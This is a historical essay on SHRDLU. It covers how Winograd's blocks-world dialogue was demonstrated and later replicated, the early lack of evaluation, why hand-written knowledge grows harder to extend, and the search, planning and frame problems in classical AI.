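Winograd put "understands" in quotation marks when he described SHRDLU in 1973. Herbert Simon (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, observed that AI researchers used such words more freely than experimental psychologists, and that "understanding" had become steadily more common over the previous five years. He also pointed out that SHRDLU can list the things a person owns but has no test of ownership.

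In the 1973 dialogue, the person tells SHRDLU that the blue pyramid is theirs, that they own blocks that are not red, and that they don't own anything that supports a pyramid. When the person asks whether they own the box, SHRDLU answers no, because the box supports whatever it contains, and it contains a pyramid. When they ask whether they own anything in the box, it names the blue block, which is a block and not red, and the blue pyramid, which they had said was theirs. Both answers are correct deductions that combine facts from several sentences.

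In an earlier printing of the dialogue, this passage is about liking instead of owning. The person says that the blue pyramid is "nice", and that they like blocks that are not red but don't like anything that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU gives the same answers about the box and its contents. Liking and owning are very different, but swapping them doesn't change the deductions, because for either word the program has little more than a relation between a person and a thing, plus whatever rules the person types.

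The gap is plainer when a later command has SHRDLU put the blue pyramid on the blue block. By the person's own rule, they would no longer own that block, because it now supports a pyramid. A human listener would have taken the remark about pyramids as a description of what the person owned at the time, and would not expect moving a pyramid to change who owns a block.

A defense of SHRDLU is that people also learn most facts about ownership from others, since nobody can see from a block whose it is. The program's grasp of "red" is not much better, because it has no camera and tests for redness by looking up an entry that Winograd supplied. If an entry in a list is enough for color, it isn't obvious why it should not be enough for ownership.

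SHRDLU can infer more from "supports" than from "owns". If B1 supports B2, then the top of B1 is not clear, the hand has to move B2 before it can lift B1, and the program has to update its entries when it does so. The program uses the fact that someone owns B2 only to answer questions about owning. SHRDLU moves the person's pyramid without asking, and it has no concept of lending, selling or stealing one. Winograd could have written theorems about these things, but they would have had to refer to other people and their promises, which are not part of SHRDLU's table world.

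Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973) described the approach behind SHRDLU as making programs handle complex English about a mini-world that the computer understands "very thoroughly". That fairly describes how SHRDLU deals with "support", "contain" and "on top of". "Own" came into the dialogue from outside the mini-world, but SHRDLU's grammar handled it so smoothly that a reader could easily miss the change. Whether SHRDLU understands English therefore depends on the word, so it is a poor question to ask about the program as a whole.

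### The shortage of trials

Winograd's standard for SHRDLU's grammar was that someone who knew nothing about the system should be able to type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect the program to understand it. Twenty years later, in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd (1991) gave a more modest account. He had worked through the famous dialogue carefully, line by line. A question from outside the dialogue had "some probability" of getting an answer, and that probability was fairly good if the question was close to a printed one in form and content. He had never tried to make the program robust enough for somebody else to use, and nobody had pressed him to, because the pressure was to produce something he could demonstrate. He thought AI had suffered a lot from this emphasis on demonstrations, which led to "Potemkin villages", systems that looked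 good in the demonstration but had too little behind them to work more generally.

By June 1973, according to Minsky and Papert, the laboratory was turning SHRDLU from a "first demonstration prototype" into a documented system, with a manual and debugging aids, that researchers could reach over the ARPA network. One group had already coupled it to a separate question-answering program. These users were mostly building on SHRDLU, and Minsky and Papert remarked that such uses did not go beyond its original formal capacity. Minsky and Papert's milestones for English were new abilities, such as extending SHRDLU by describing the extension in English, and none measured how many of a newcomer's sentences the existing program could handle.

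This was normal for the time. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, Tennant (1980) found that only four of the 42 papers on language at the main international AI conference of 1977 described any attempt at evaluation beyond a few examples that had worked. Papers typically described a program and listed about twenty sentences it had analyzed correctly, without reporting its failures or where the sentences came from. Tennant argued that such samples show what a system can do but do not measure its performance.

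He demonstrated the problem with PLANES, a program that answered questions about aircraft flights and maintenance. He printed twelve questions and requests and invited readers to guess which ones PLANES had interpreted correctly. It had managed five. PLANES could interpret "How many NOR hours did plane 3 have in June '73" but not "How many hours did plane 3 have of NOR". The wording doesn't show which sentences it could handle, so a reader who saw only the successes would probably have expected the others to work too.

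Tennant also quoted a 1976 survey by Petrick, which named LUNAR, Woods's program for answering questions about moon rocks, as the single exception to the general lack of trials with a system's intended users. Woods (1978) reported in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that an early version of LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly at a 1971 demonstration. It failed on 12% because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and on 10% because of real difficulties with grammar or meaning. The people asking were not told how to phrase their questions, which were entered exactly as asked.

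The trial still favored LUNAR, because it included only questions about things in the data base and excluded comparisons, which LUNAR could not yet handle and which occur throughout SHRDLU's dialogue. The clerical errors were easy to correct, but 90% would be a generous reading of the result, since correcting one fault often exposes another. Woods acknowledged that LUNAR had never been fully tested in real operational use. Even so, the figures are some evidence of how a program handles strangers' questions, which SHRDLU's dialogue cannot provide. LUNAR also had a much larger vocabulary than SHRDLU, about 3,500 words, and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses.

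A program that handled each new sentence correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, would have about a one in a hundred chance of getting through 44 in a row, as SHRDLU did in the dialogue. At LUNAR's 78%, the chance would be about one in 56,000. Either SHRDLU was far more reliable than LUNAR, or Winograd chose and adjusted the sentences until they worked. His 1991 account supports the second explanation. The dialogue is good evidence that each of SHRDLU's mechanisms worked on at least one difficult sentence, and Winograd's detailed description makes it unlikely that many of them were tricks. But the dialogue gives almost no information about how often they worked on other people's sentences.

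### Rebuilding the dialogue

Running the original program could in principle still settle the question, but it has not survived in a form that reproduces the dialogue. According to Hesse (2025), in *SHRDLU*, a demonstration called TWDEMO still runs on software that imitates the PDP-10, but it plays back prerecorded replies and movements taken from real SHRDLU output. The surviving source code reproduces only part of the demonstration, and a version that produced all of it, if one ever existed, is hard to find.

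Hesse gave the dialogue's requests to several programs and scored each program's responses out of 41. One was a version of SHRDLU that students in Missouri had translated into a newer form of LISP, and the others were OpenAI language models. The models received the state of the table as text and could use SHRDLU's basic actions of moving the hand, grasping and letting go.

| Program | Score out of 41 | Cost | Time |
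|---|---|---|---|
| TWDEMO (recorded replies) | 40 | unknown | unknown |
| Students' translation of SHRDLU | 13 | almost nothing | almost none |
| GPT-5 nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| GPT-5 Pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 hours 26 minutes |

The translated SHRDLU probably scored low because of the version of the source code that the students started from, so its score does not show what the original could do. Reviving old code can easily introduce other errors. The web page *SHRDLU resurrection*, which collects attempts to revive the program, describes a modern interpreter for the original's dialect of LISP that returned the wrong result for a basic list operation.

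GPT-5 Pro came close to a full score without any theorems about blocks, but it averaged about eight minutes per request, while SHRDLU took seconds on a 1970 computer. Hesse ran each program only once and described the scoring as somewhat ad hoc, because the programs made different choices that led to different scenes. The dialogue has also been in print for half a century, so it may have been in the models' training text.

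Patrick van Bergen (2022) instead wrote a new program, NLI-GO, with its own hand-written rules. It handles the question "why?" with a rule for incomplete sentences. The rule contains a path to the missing words, which leads to the previous sentence and then to the verb phrase inside it. The previous sentence is "When did you pick it up", so NLI-GO copies "pick it up" and completes the question as "Why did you pick it up?" NLI-GO still has to work out what "it" refers to.

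Van Bergen completed the first full replication of the dialogue in June 2023. Explicit rules can evidently produce every reply in it, so it is hard to dismiss as a mere show. But van Bergen knew all the sentences in advance and could write rules until each one worked, as Winograd said he had done. Neither program has a success rate to compare with LUNAR's 78%.

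## Why each new piece of hand-written knowledge disturbed the rest

Even if SHRDLU had handled every sentence about its table, it could not have talked about anything else. To give it a larger subject, someone would have had to write more assertions, theorems and word definitions. The amount of work depends on how many pieces of knowledge the subject requires, and on how often a new piece makes an existing one false or breaks a program that relies on it. A telephone directory holds a lot of knowledge with almost no such interdependence, because a clerk can add a subscriber without looking at the other entries.

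Suppose, for illustration, that each new piece of knowledge forces the programmer to revise a fixed share p of the existing pieces. Writing n pieces then takes about p·n²/2 revisions. If p is 1 percent, a model of 100 pieces needs about 50 revisions, but a model of 10,000 pieces needs about 500,000. If each new piece instead affects only three others, whatever the model's size, 10,000 pieces need about 30,000 revisions.

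Minsky and Papert estimated that a powerful intelligence needs "less than a million statements", but their estimate covers only the number of statements. If each new statement required revising three old ones, a million statements would take about three million revisions, which a large team could manage, but if each required revising 1 percent of the existing statements, the total would be about five billion. Minsky and Papert did say that someone would have to organize the knowledge, but they had no measurement of how many old statements a new one would disturb.

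Bertram Raphael, another of Minsky's students at MIT, ran into this problem with a program that had only a few relations. His SIR accepted sentences such as "A nostril is part of a nose" and "A professor is a teacher", and could work out whether a nostril is part of a professor. According to Winograd, SIR had no general way of combining relations such as "part of", "owns" and "is a kind of", so special parts of the program handled the interactions between them. Four relations make six pairs that might interact, and twenty make 190. Raphael wrote in 1964 that in a program like this "each change in a subprogram may affect more of the other subprograms", until the whole might become "too unwieldy for further experimentation".

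### Four levels of knowledge

Winograd thought PLANNER would avoid Raphael's trouble, because a programmer could write each theorem without knowing which others would use it. But he did not expect all knowledge to be equally easy to add. At the end of his 1971 report he distinguished four levels, listed here from hardest to easiest to change.

| Level | Winograd's examples | Where it is in SHRDLU | How to change it |
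|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | the type of parser, the notation for facts | PLANNER and the other special languages | rebuild the system |
| Framework | the grammar of English, the categories for objects, actions and time | grammar programs, theorems that keep track of the table | make matching changes in several places |
| Details | word meanings, "first clear off its top" | dictionary entries, separate theorems | write an entry or a theorem |
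| Specific facts | the green cube supports the red pyramid | assertions | add or erase an assertion |

Winograd estimated that a programmer could let a noun phrase consist of a number alone, as in "I want three", by adding one or two lines to SHRDLU's grammar. A new type of modifying clause might take a dozen small additions in different places, and the programmer would need a deeper understanding of the whole grammar. Winograd thought that rules for small fragments of English look independent only because the fragments are small. In a grammar for the whole language, he expected that programmers would have to fit any addition carefully into "a tangled web".

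Winograd was not greatly worried, because people learn the framework over years and seldom change it after childhood. A programmer could therefore take time over it and then add details and facts quickly. This works for the grammar, since English stays much the same when the subject changes. It works less well for the categories, and he himself remarked that talking about toy blocks and talking about love stories take different sets of concepts. A child's framework already covers both, but SHRDLU's covered only the blocks, so anyone who gave it a new subject would have had to make slow changes to the framework itself.

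Two of Winograd's examples show how adding a word's grammar differs from adding its meaning. A programmer can add "cat", "purple" and "walk" to the grammar with a single line of LISP, which records that "cat" is a singular noun, "purple" an adjective and "walk" an intransitive verb. The meaning of "purple" is also easy to add, since it can follow the pattern of the other colors, but "walk" would need theorems about how things walk, in a world where nothing moves unless the robot hand moves it.

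The other example is "face", as in the face of a block. Winograd said it was a bit deceptive for a program to accept new words as simply as SHRDLU had accepted "steeple", and that no simple definition could add "face". SHRDLU would have to treat a face as part of an object but not as an object itself, which could affect the model wherever it uses the relation "part".

In SHRDLU, the parts of a stack are blocks, and the hand can remove one by picking it up. Faces are parts of a block, but nobody can pick up a face. If the programmer entered faces as ordinary objects, the five blocks in the starting scene would add thirty objects, and SHRDLU would count them when someone asked how many things are behind the box. The programmer would also have to reconsider color, because a block with one red face and five green ones is neither a red block nor clearly a green one.

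### A block that rests on two others

A bridge disturbs more of the model, even though it needs no new kind of object. Suppose Winograd had wanted SHRDLU to lay a long flat block, the plank, across the blocks B1 and B3, with a gap between them. In the style of the starting scene, the plank takes eight assertions: its noun, color, shape and position, its two supporters, and the facts that its top is clear and that the hand can pick it up. But SHRDLU allows each object only one supporter, which must be directly under its center, and the plank's center is over the gap. The theorem for letting go would therefore fail, and the hand would never release the plank.

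The rule for finding a supporter therefore has to change so that the program lists every object whose top touches the underside of the plank, then checks that the plank balances. Suppose the plank runs from 100 to 700, so its center is at 400. If it touches B1 from 100 to 200 and B3 from 500 to 600, the center lies between the outer edges of the two contacts and the plank stays up. If B3 stood between 250 and 350, the plank would tip to the right. The old rule needed no separate balance test, since an object with a supporter under its center always balances. If the hand then put a block on the overhanging end of the plank, whether the plank stayed up would depend on the weights of both, which SHRDLU does not record.

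The meaning of the stored facts also changes. "B1 supports the plank" used to imply that B1 held the plank up alone, and now implies only that it helps. When the hand takes the plank away, the program has to erase two SUPPORT entries and check two tops. The theorem for clearing a block would not need to change, because the plank is just one more thing to remove.

The theorem for grasping would also have to check for anything overhead. Until now, a clear top meant that the hand could reach an object. A small pyramid in the gap under the plank has nothing on top of it, so SHRDLU would correctly record its top as clear, but the hand comes down from above and would hit the plank.

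Finding space for the plank is also harder. To put B2 on the table, for example, the program looks for room on one surface, but the plank needs room on two surfaces at the same height and the right distance apart. If no two blocks are suitably placed, SHRDLU has to move two into position first, which requires a new theorem.

The theorem that records what is in the box would also give a wrong result. If one end of the plank rested on a tall block inside the box and the other on a block outside, PLANNER would find that the block inside supports the plank and record that the box contains the plank.

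A bridge made of a plank resting on two blocks would affect even the way SHRDLU handled English. Late in the dialogue, the person asks about something that is not as wide as "the thing that supports it". The word "the" is correct only if each object has a single supporter. With a bridge in the scene, Winograd would have had to decide whether SHRDLU should compare the plank with each block or ask the person what they meant.

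Writing the model in logic would not remove the problem, but it would make the problem easier to find. The old rule would be:

∀x ∀y ∀z [supports(y, x) ∧ supports(z, x) → y = z]

The formula means that if y and z both support x, then y and z are the same thing. If the programmer adds that B1 and B3 both support the plank, it follows that B1 and B3 are the same block. Since they have different positions, the model is now inconsistent, and the programmer has to withdraw the rule. Here the rule is at least in one place, whereas in SHRDLU no single statement gives it, and the programmer would have to read the programs to find out which of them assume it.

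### Why useful concepts are the hard ones to change

Winograd connected the parts of his program on purpose. In his Tokyo lectures, he said that the meaning of a concept "depends on its interconnection with all of the other concepts in the model". If so, adding a concept will change the meaning of some old ones, as adding the bridge changes the meaning of "support".

This also explains why "own" was so easy to add in the dialogue, since hardly anything else in SHRDLU used it. The theorems for grasping, clearing, finding space and recording the contents of the box all relied on "support", directly or indirectly, so changing it could cause trouble in any of them. A programmer who wanted SHRDLU to understand ownership as well as it understood support would have faced the same risk.

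Words with several meanings raise a similar difficulty. SHRDLU takes "pick up" to mean grasping and lifting if the command is about one object, but putting away in the box if it is about several, as in "pick up all of your toys". Wilks pointed out that neither procedure helps with "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train", and that "block" can also mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition. A programmer can add each meaning, but must also revise the test that chose among the old ones, because counting the objects is no longer enough. Wilks thought critics would say that Winograd had tied his account of meaning to the blocks in a way that kept it from being extended to ordinary situations. He added that Winograd's defenders could reply that nobody had shown this.

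Even simple, true facts can cause errors if a program uses them in the wrong way. Some programs of the time stored knowledge as a network of linked words and interpreted a sentence by finding the shortest path between its words. Winograd described a path that runs from "goose" to "quill" to "pen" to "ink" and could continue to "spot". Each link is reasonable, but a program given "I spotted a goose" might find this path before the right one. The more links the network has, the more false short paths it contains. Adding a link was easy, but it could make the program misinterpret sentences it had handled correctly before.

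By the end of his 1971 report, Winograd no longer presented growth as a matter of adding theorems. He wrote that widening the program's knowledge would take much more than bigger memories or faster lookup, because a large body of knowledge "must be highly structured". One of the structures he mentioned was a set of separate contexts, each with its own vocabulary and information, which the much larger Cyc project later adopted. He had tried none of these structures on a large scale. The title of his 1973 conference paper, *Breaking the Complexity Barrier again*, suggests that he had come to see complexity as the obstacle. According to Wilks, Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU within about a year of its publication as a book and begun a new system on entirely different principles.

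### XCON, a system that did grow

SHRDLU never grew beyond its tabletop world, so it gives no evidence of how difficult growth would have been. Such evidence does exist for XCON, first called R1, an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules to a narrow task). In *The Formative Years*, McDermott described its task as configuring VAX-11 computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Given a customer's order, XCON identified missing or unsuitable parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

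XCON was made of production rules, each consisting of a condition and an action. A rule acts when its condition matches the facts in a shared memory. Rules do not call one another, and one rule can influence another only by changing those facts. This notation looks ideal for adding knowledge piece by piece.

In practice the rules can still interfere with one another. Suppose one rule puts the next circuit board into any free slot, and a new rule reserves the third slot for a tape controller. Neither rule refers to the other, but the new one is useless if the old one fills that slot first. The person who adds the new rule has to know which other rules could act at the same moment, and that requires knowing the whole set.

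DEC received the first version of XCON, with about 750 rules, in 1980. It could configure many orders, but people trained in rule-based programming had to correct and extend its rules before DEC could depend on it. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page from Middlesex University. According to the same page, the shortcomings of simple rule-based systems meant that DEC later needed an expensive rewrite to get the system working properly again.

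XCON is a counterexample to any claim that hand-written knowledge cannot grow. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the same task. But the task was narrow and an engineer could tell whether a configuration was right, so conditions were about as favorable as they get outside a microworld. Interdependence among the rules also explains only part of the maintenance work, because a computer manufacturer keeps changing its products and even perfectly independent rules would have needed updating.

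### Is this only the ordinary trouble with software?

Changing one part of an ordinary payroll program can also break another, which raises the question of whether knowledge representation adds anything to the usual difficulty. Winograd saw the resemblance and warned his Tokyo audience that rewriting one subroutine may upset the routines that call it. He also said that programmers should think of a program as a growing thing. Computing a square root is a closed problem, but handling a company's finances is not, and a program for it has to adapt to unexpected demands even if its programmers made no mistakes.

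The usual remedy is modular design, in which programmers divide a program into parts that exchange only a few agreed kinds of request and result and keep everything else private. This works very well for changes inside a part. Winograd could have replaced SHRDLU's whole method of finding empty space without changing any theorem, as long as the new method still returned a position.

The bridge is a different sort of change, because the answer to "what supports this?" becomes a list instead of a single name. Every part of the program that uses the answer must then handle a list. A designer who expected bridges could have used a list from the beginning, and most of the repairs would then have been small. Modular design protects a program against changes its designer foresaw, but the designer of a model of everyday life can foresee only some of the changes it will need.

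Dividing a program differently may also just move the interaction elsewhere. If one routine does all the addition, a programmer has to rewrite it to introduce a new kind of number. Hewitt, who had designed PLANNER, proposed that each kind of number have its own procedure for addition. A programmer could then introduce fractions without changing the procedure for whole numbers, but adding a fraction to a whole number involves both procedures, and Winograd noted that they need some way to determine which can handle the other.

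The designer of ordinary software can choose the concepts its users work with. A payroll program can require that every employee have exactly one job title, and the company will fill in its forms accordingly. But a program that converses about everyday objects has to work with the concepts people already have, and they will mention bridges even if the designer didn't allow for them.

Logic comes closest to keeping each piece of knowledge separate, since a logical statement is true or false whatever else the program contains. Winograd thought programs that reasoned this way were less efficient as a result. He reported that they usually handled fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten.

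## The cost of searching for conclusions and of tracking change

A programmer who writes knowledge as separate logical statements can add one without rewriting the rest. The program still has to find the conclusions that follow from the statements, and it has to update the statements when objects move. A program can have either problem without the other, though people often treat them as one. It could have a perfect record of the table but take too long to work out how to build a tower, or it could plan the tower quickly from a record that is out of date.

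### Searching with a uniform procedure

The theorem provers that Winograd criticized mostly used resolution, a method that John Alan Robinson published in 1965. A program using resolution writes each statement as a list of alternatives, at least one of which is true. "All humans are fallible" becomes "x is not human, or x is fallible". To show that Turing is fallible, the program assumes that he is not. This rules out the second alternative for Turing, so he must not be human. But the data base contains the statement that Turing is human, which contradicts this, so the assumption is false and Turing is fallible.

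Resolution works the same way for every subject, which is why Winograd called it a uniform procedure. It is also complete, meaning that it will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the statements. A user could therefore describe any subject in a neutral notation without knowing how the program would use the description. Winograd granted that these were "very pretty properties" but thought that they required too much computation. A uniform prover became very slow when given a large set of axioms, even one far smaller than a program would need to understand English.

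The search slows down because each conclusion can be used to draw more conclusions. Suppose a program combines every pair of statements it can, round after round, and one pair in ten yields something new. Starting from 100 statements, it draws about 500 conclusions in the first round, 17,000 in the second and 16 million in the third. Starting from 200, it draws about 2,000, then 240,000, then 2.9 billion. Doubling the statements multiplies the number of conclusions in the third round by about 180, although the proof may need only a few of the statements.

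Real provers avoided some of this waste, and the figures assume that the new statements are related to the old ones. If the first hundred were about blocks and the second hundred about cheese, no statement from one group could combine with any from the other, and the work would only double. But Winograd wanted concepts to be densely connected, because he thought their meaning lay in the connections. The facts most worth adding to a model therefore also enlarge the search most.

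When given something false to prove, a complete proof procedure tries every possible proof before it stops, and with some sets of statements it never stops. Winograd suspected that completeness was a fault, since a program without it can be written to give up at a sensible point. A uniform prover also starts from scratch with every question. Guiding the search was awkward too. Users who wanted to radically change the search strategy of QA3, Cordell Green's question-answering program, had to know LISP and rewrite parts of the program.

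Winograd's remedy was to use PLANNER, which lets programmers write advice into its theorems. Programmers can still have PLANNER try everything, but Winograd expected to need this "blind man" mode only rarely. He suggested that a more advanced program could store any proof it found that way and try the same method first the next time. He expected some readers to consider it cheating to give a theorem prover clues, and answered that programmers could still write the theorems independently of one another.

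SHRDLU is weak evidence for that answer, because Winograd knew the domain and had removed most of the search by hand. It did not show how PLANNER would perform with thousands of theorems and patchier advice.

### PLANNER's backtracking

Gerald Sussman, who had helped write SHRDLU's version of PLANNER, soon came to think that the language's central mechanism, automatic backtracking, was a mistake. He and Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote about XCON) argued in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning* (Sussman and McDermott, 1972) that it encourages inefficient algorithms and hides from programmers what their programs are doing. They also thought that PLANNER misled its users with commands that were less powerful than their names suggested.

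Suppose a PLANNER program has three steps: choose a block, choose a place for it, and check that the block is red. If the block is green, PLANNER goes back to its latest choice, the place, and tries another, although changing the place cannot make the block red. With 20 free places and ten blocks, of which only the last one tried is red, the program fails 180 times before it succeeds. If the color check comes before the choice of place, it fails nine times. Both versions look reasonable and give the right answer, so the programmer may not notice the difference until the domain grows.

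An earlier version of the memo, *Why Conniving is Better*, held that a good programming language should discourage bad algorithms as well as make programming easier. Sussman and McDermott's own language, CONNIVER, left the programmer to decide when to backtrack and which alternative to try. This removed the hidden waste but required the programmer to understand how the theorems work together, which Hewitt had designed PLANNER to make unnecessary.

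### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The amount of computation that search requires soon became part of an argument about funding. James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor famous for his work on fluid dynamics, reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognize the implications of the "combinatorial explosion". This was his term for the explosive growth in the number of ways to group the items in a body of knowledge as more items are added.

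Lighthill devoted a postscript to Winograd's thesis. He found it exceptionally good and a pleasure to read, and reported that it had revived some researchers' optimism about AI as a whole. He did not share that optimism. He wrote that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a table of blocks, and that any extension to a much wider subject "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

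Lighthill gave no calculation to support this. He also credited SHRDLU's handling of ambiguous sentences to "classical theorem proving techniques", although Winograd had rejected the classical provers for much the same reason Lighthill did. His argument in the rest of the report was stronger. He found that programs for chess, chemistry and abstract puzzles had worked only when their authors had put in a large amount of human knowledge about the subject. If that was the rule, each new subject would need its own knowledge, and success with blocks was little guide to how much work other subjects would take.

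In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the AI researcher John McCarthy replied that Lighthill had mistaken the combinatorial explosion for a new discovery. AI researchers had recognized it from the beginning, he wrote, and a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, is a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general theorem provers, and he criticized the inventors of PLANNER for similar hopes. But he thought Lighthill had missed the greater difficulty of finding ways to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all.

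Chess later supported McCarthy on one point, that a combinatorial explosion can be controlled, at least in a game whose rules and pieces are all known. Lighthill had noted that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs and that masters beat them easily. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very large numbers of positions and scoring them with an evaluation function that people had helped design.

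### How hard it is to plan with blocks

The blocks world allows an exact calculation of the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to stack n blocks in k towers follows from lining up the blocks in a row, which can be done in n! orders. Cutting the row at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps makes the towers, and dividing by k! corrects for counting the same towers in different orders. Adding the results for every k gives the totals below. The last column gives the most moves that a simple method could need to turn any arrangement into any other.

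| Blocks | Possible arrangements | Most moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 501 | 8 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 18 |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 38 |

A program that examined a million arrangements per second would take a minute to check every arrangement of ten blocks and about ten million years to check every arrangement of twenty. The totals grow even faster when blocks have extra properties. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (Asai, 2018) presents a picture version of the blocks world, designed for testing programs, in which each block can be polished or unpolished. Three blocks can be arranged on three separate stacks in 60 ways, and this property raises the number of states to 480. With five blocks, it raises the number from 2,520 to 80,640.

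The simple method doesn't search through the possible arrangements. It puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. If the method also leaves alone any block that is already in its final position, with everything beneath it in place, it never takes more than twice as many moves as the shortest plan, because every block it moves would have to move at least once in any plan. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper that used the blocks world to test language models, likewise noted that the number of states grows factorially while the length of the shortest solution to its puzzles grows only roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

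Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. A method that always gave a shortest plan in a time bounded by some fixed power of the number of blocks would yield similarly fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to what they called deadlocks, in which none of several blocks can be put in its final position until another of them has been moved.

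Suppose A is on B, which is on C, and D is on E, which is on F. The goal is to have A on F, D on C and E on B. A can't move onto F until D and E are out of the way, and neither D nor E can reach its place until A is off the other tower. This is a deadlock, and some block has to go to the table temporarily to break it. If the program starts with A, it needs five moves: A to the table, B to the table, D onto C, E onto B and A onto F. If it starts with D, it has to put E on the table too and needs six. The simple method, which puts every block on the table before building, takes seven. These choices are easy to compare, but with hundreds of blocks one move may break several deadlocks at once, so the best choice of blocks to put on the table depends on all the deadlocks together.

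Even so, programs written specially for blocks work well. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux present a program that finds the shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks. The title of their 1995 report, *Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second*, refers to plans that are only close to the shortest. Computers have become much faster since then, so for about thirty years the number of blocks has not been a practical obstacle to planning.

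The simple method depends on features of the blocks world that other domains lack, above all a table with room for everything. If the table had only three places for towers, and no block could rest on a smaller one, the problem would become the Tower of Hanoi. Moving a tower of ten blocks would then take 1,023 moves instead of at most 18. The ten blocks would also have only 59,049 possible arrangements, about a thousandth of the number in the ordinary blocks world, so the number of arrangements is a poor guide to how long a plan has to be. For planning in general, where a designer may write any facts and actions, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are harder than finding the shortest plan in the blocks world, which is NP-hard.

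Planning programs that accept any domain can't rely on a method worked out by hand for each one. Since the late 1990s, many have derived their own guidance by solving an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. A famous puzzle called Sussman's anomaly shows how this works. Block C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that pursues the two goals one at a time either puts A on B first and must take it off again to move B, or puts B on C first and buries A deeper.

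If nothing ever became false, so that a block stayed clear even after something landed on it, five actions would suffice: lift C off A, pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B, and stack it on C. The true shortest plan has six, because the hand also has to put C down. A planner can quickly estimate plan length this way for every situation it reaches and choose actions that lower the estimate. Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, had already shown that Sussman's anomaly is not difficult, given the right algorithm. These estimates also weaken Lighthill's objection, because although people still write down the facts and actions of the domain, the program now works out which actions look promising.

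### Facts that an action leaves alone

In 1969, several years before his exchange with Lighthill, McCarthy had met a difficulty that better search would not remove. He and Patrick Hayes were describing actions in the situation calculus, a logic in which each fact holds in a particular situation and each action leads to a new one. Their example was a person who looks up someone's number in the telephone book and then dials it. From the premises that the caller has a book and a telephone, that the book lists the number, and that the other person is at home, they could not prove that the two would end up talking. The premises did not rule out that the caller's telephone had vanished during the lookup, or that the lookup had caused the other person to leave home.

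McCarthy and Hayes could repair the proof by adding that looking up a number does not affect telephones or people's whereabouts. But they saw that with n actions and m changeable facts, they might have to write mn such conditions. They called the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged, without stating every unchanged fact, the frame problem. Hayes later wrote, as quoted in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, that one feels there should be an economical way to give only the changes, "yet there doesn't seem to be any other way to do it". Philosophers have since used the name for a much broader question about how a mind decides what is relevant, and *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes the two.

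Asai gives the four-action version of the blocks world that planning researchers commonly use. It is written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for describing a domain's objects, facts and actions in a form that general planning programs can read.

| Action | Needed beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x from the table | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty |
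| Put x down on the table | hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

With ten blocks, there are 90 possible facts of the form "x is on y". Each block can also be on the table, clear or in the hand, which adds 30 facts, and the hand can be empty, which adds one, for a total of 121. The hand can pick up or put down any of the ten blocks and can stack or unstack 90 pairs, so there are 200 actions. (Three blocks give 18 actions, the number in the model that *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learned from images.) Each action might affect each fact, so there are 24,200 pairs to consider. Picking up and putting down change four facts each, and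 stacking and unstacking change five, so the action changes the fact in only 980 of the pairs and leaves it unchanged in the other 23,220. With 100 blocks, the share of changes falls from 4 percent to about 0.05 percent.

A logician could replace the 23,220 separate sentences with far fewer, because one sentence with variables covers many cases, such as "if x is on the table and the hand picks up some other block, x is still on the table". Four kinds of action and five predicates give only 20 combinations. But a domain with 1,000 kinds of action and 1,000 predicates has a million, and nearly all the sentences would state that an action leaves an unrelated fact unchanged, for example that painting a door does not change the price of fish.

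Writing the sentences is only part of the work, since a theorem prover then has to use them. Winograd pointed out that in such a system "B1 is on B2" can't be a simple axiom, because it stops being true when someone moves B1. It has to become "B1 is on B2 in situation S0". To find out whether one block is still on another after a series of moves, the prover must work back through every move and show that it didn't change that fact. People skip this work because they know that nobody touched the blocks.

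### Stating only the changes

Winograd's solution was to have the data base represent the current state of the table. A theorem for moving a red block leaves the assertion about a green one unchanged, so nobody has to write that the green block is still where it was. Winograd remarked that a function for erasing axioms looks strange to someone who thinks of axioms as logical truths, but natural to someone who thinks of them as the state of the world.

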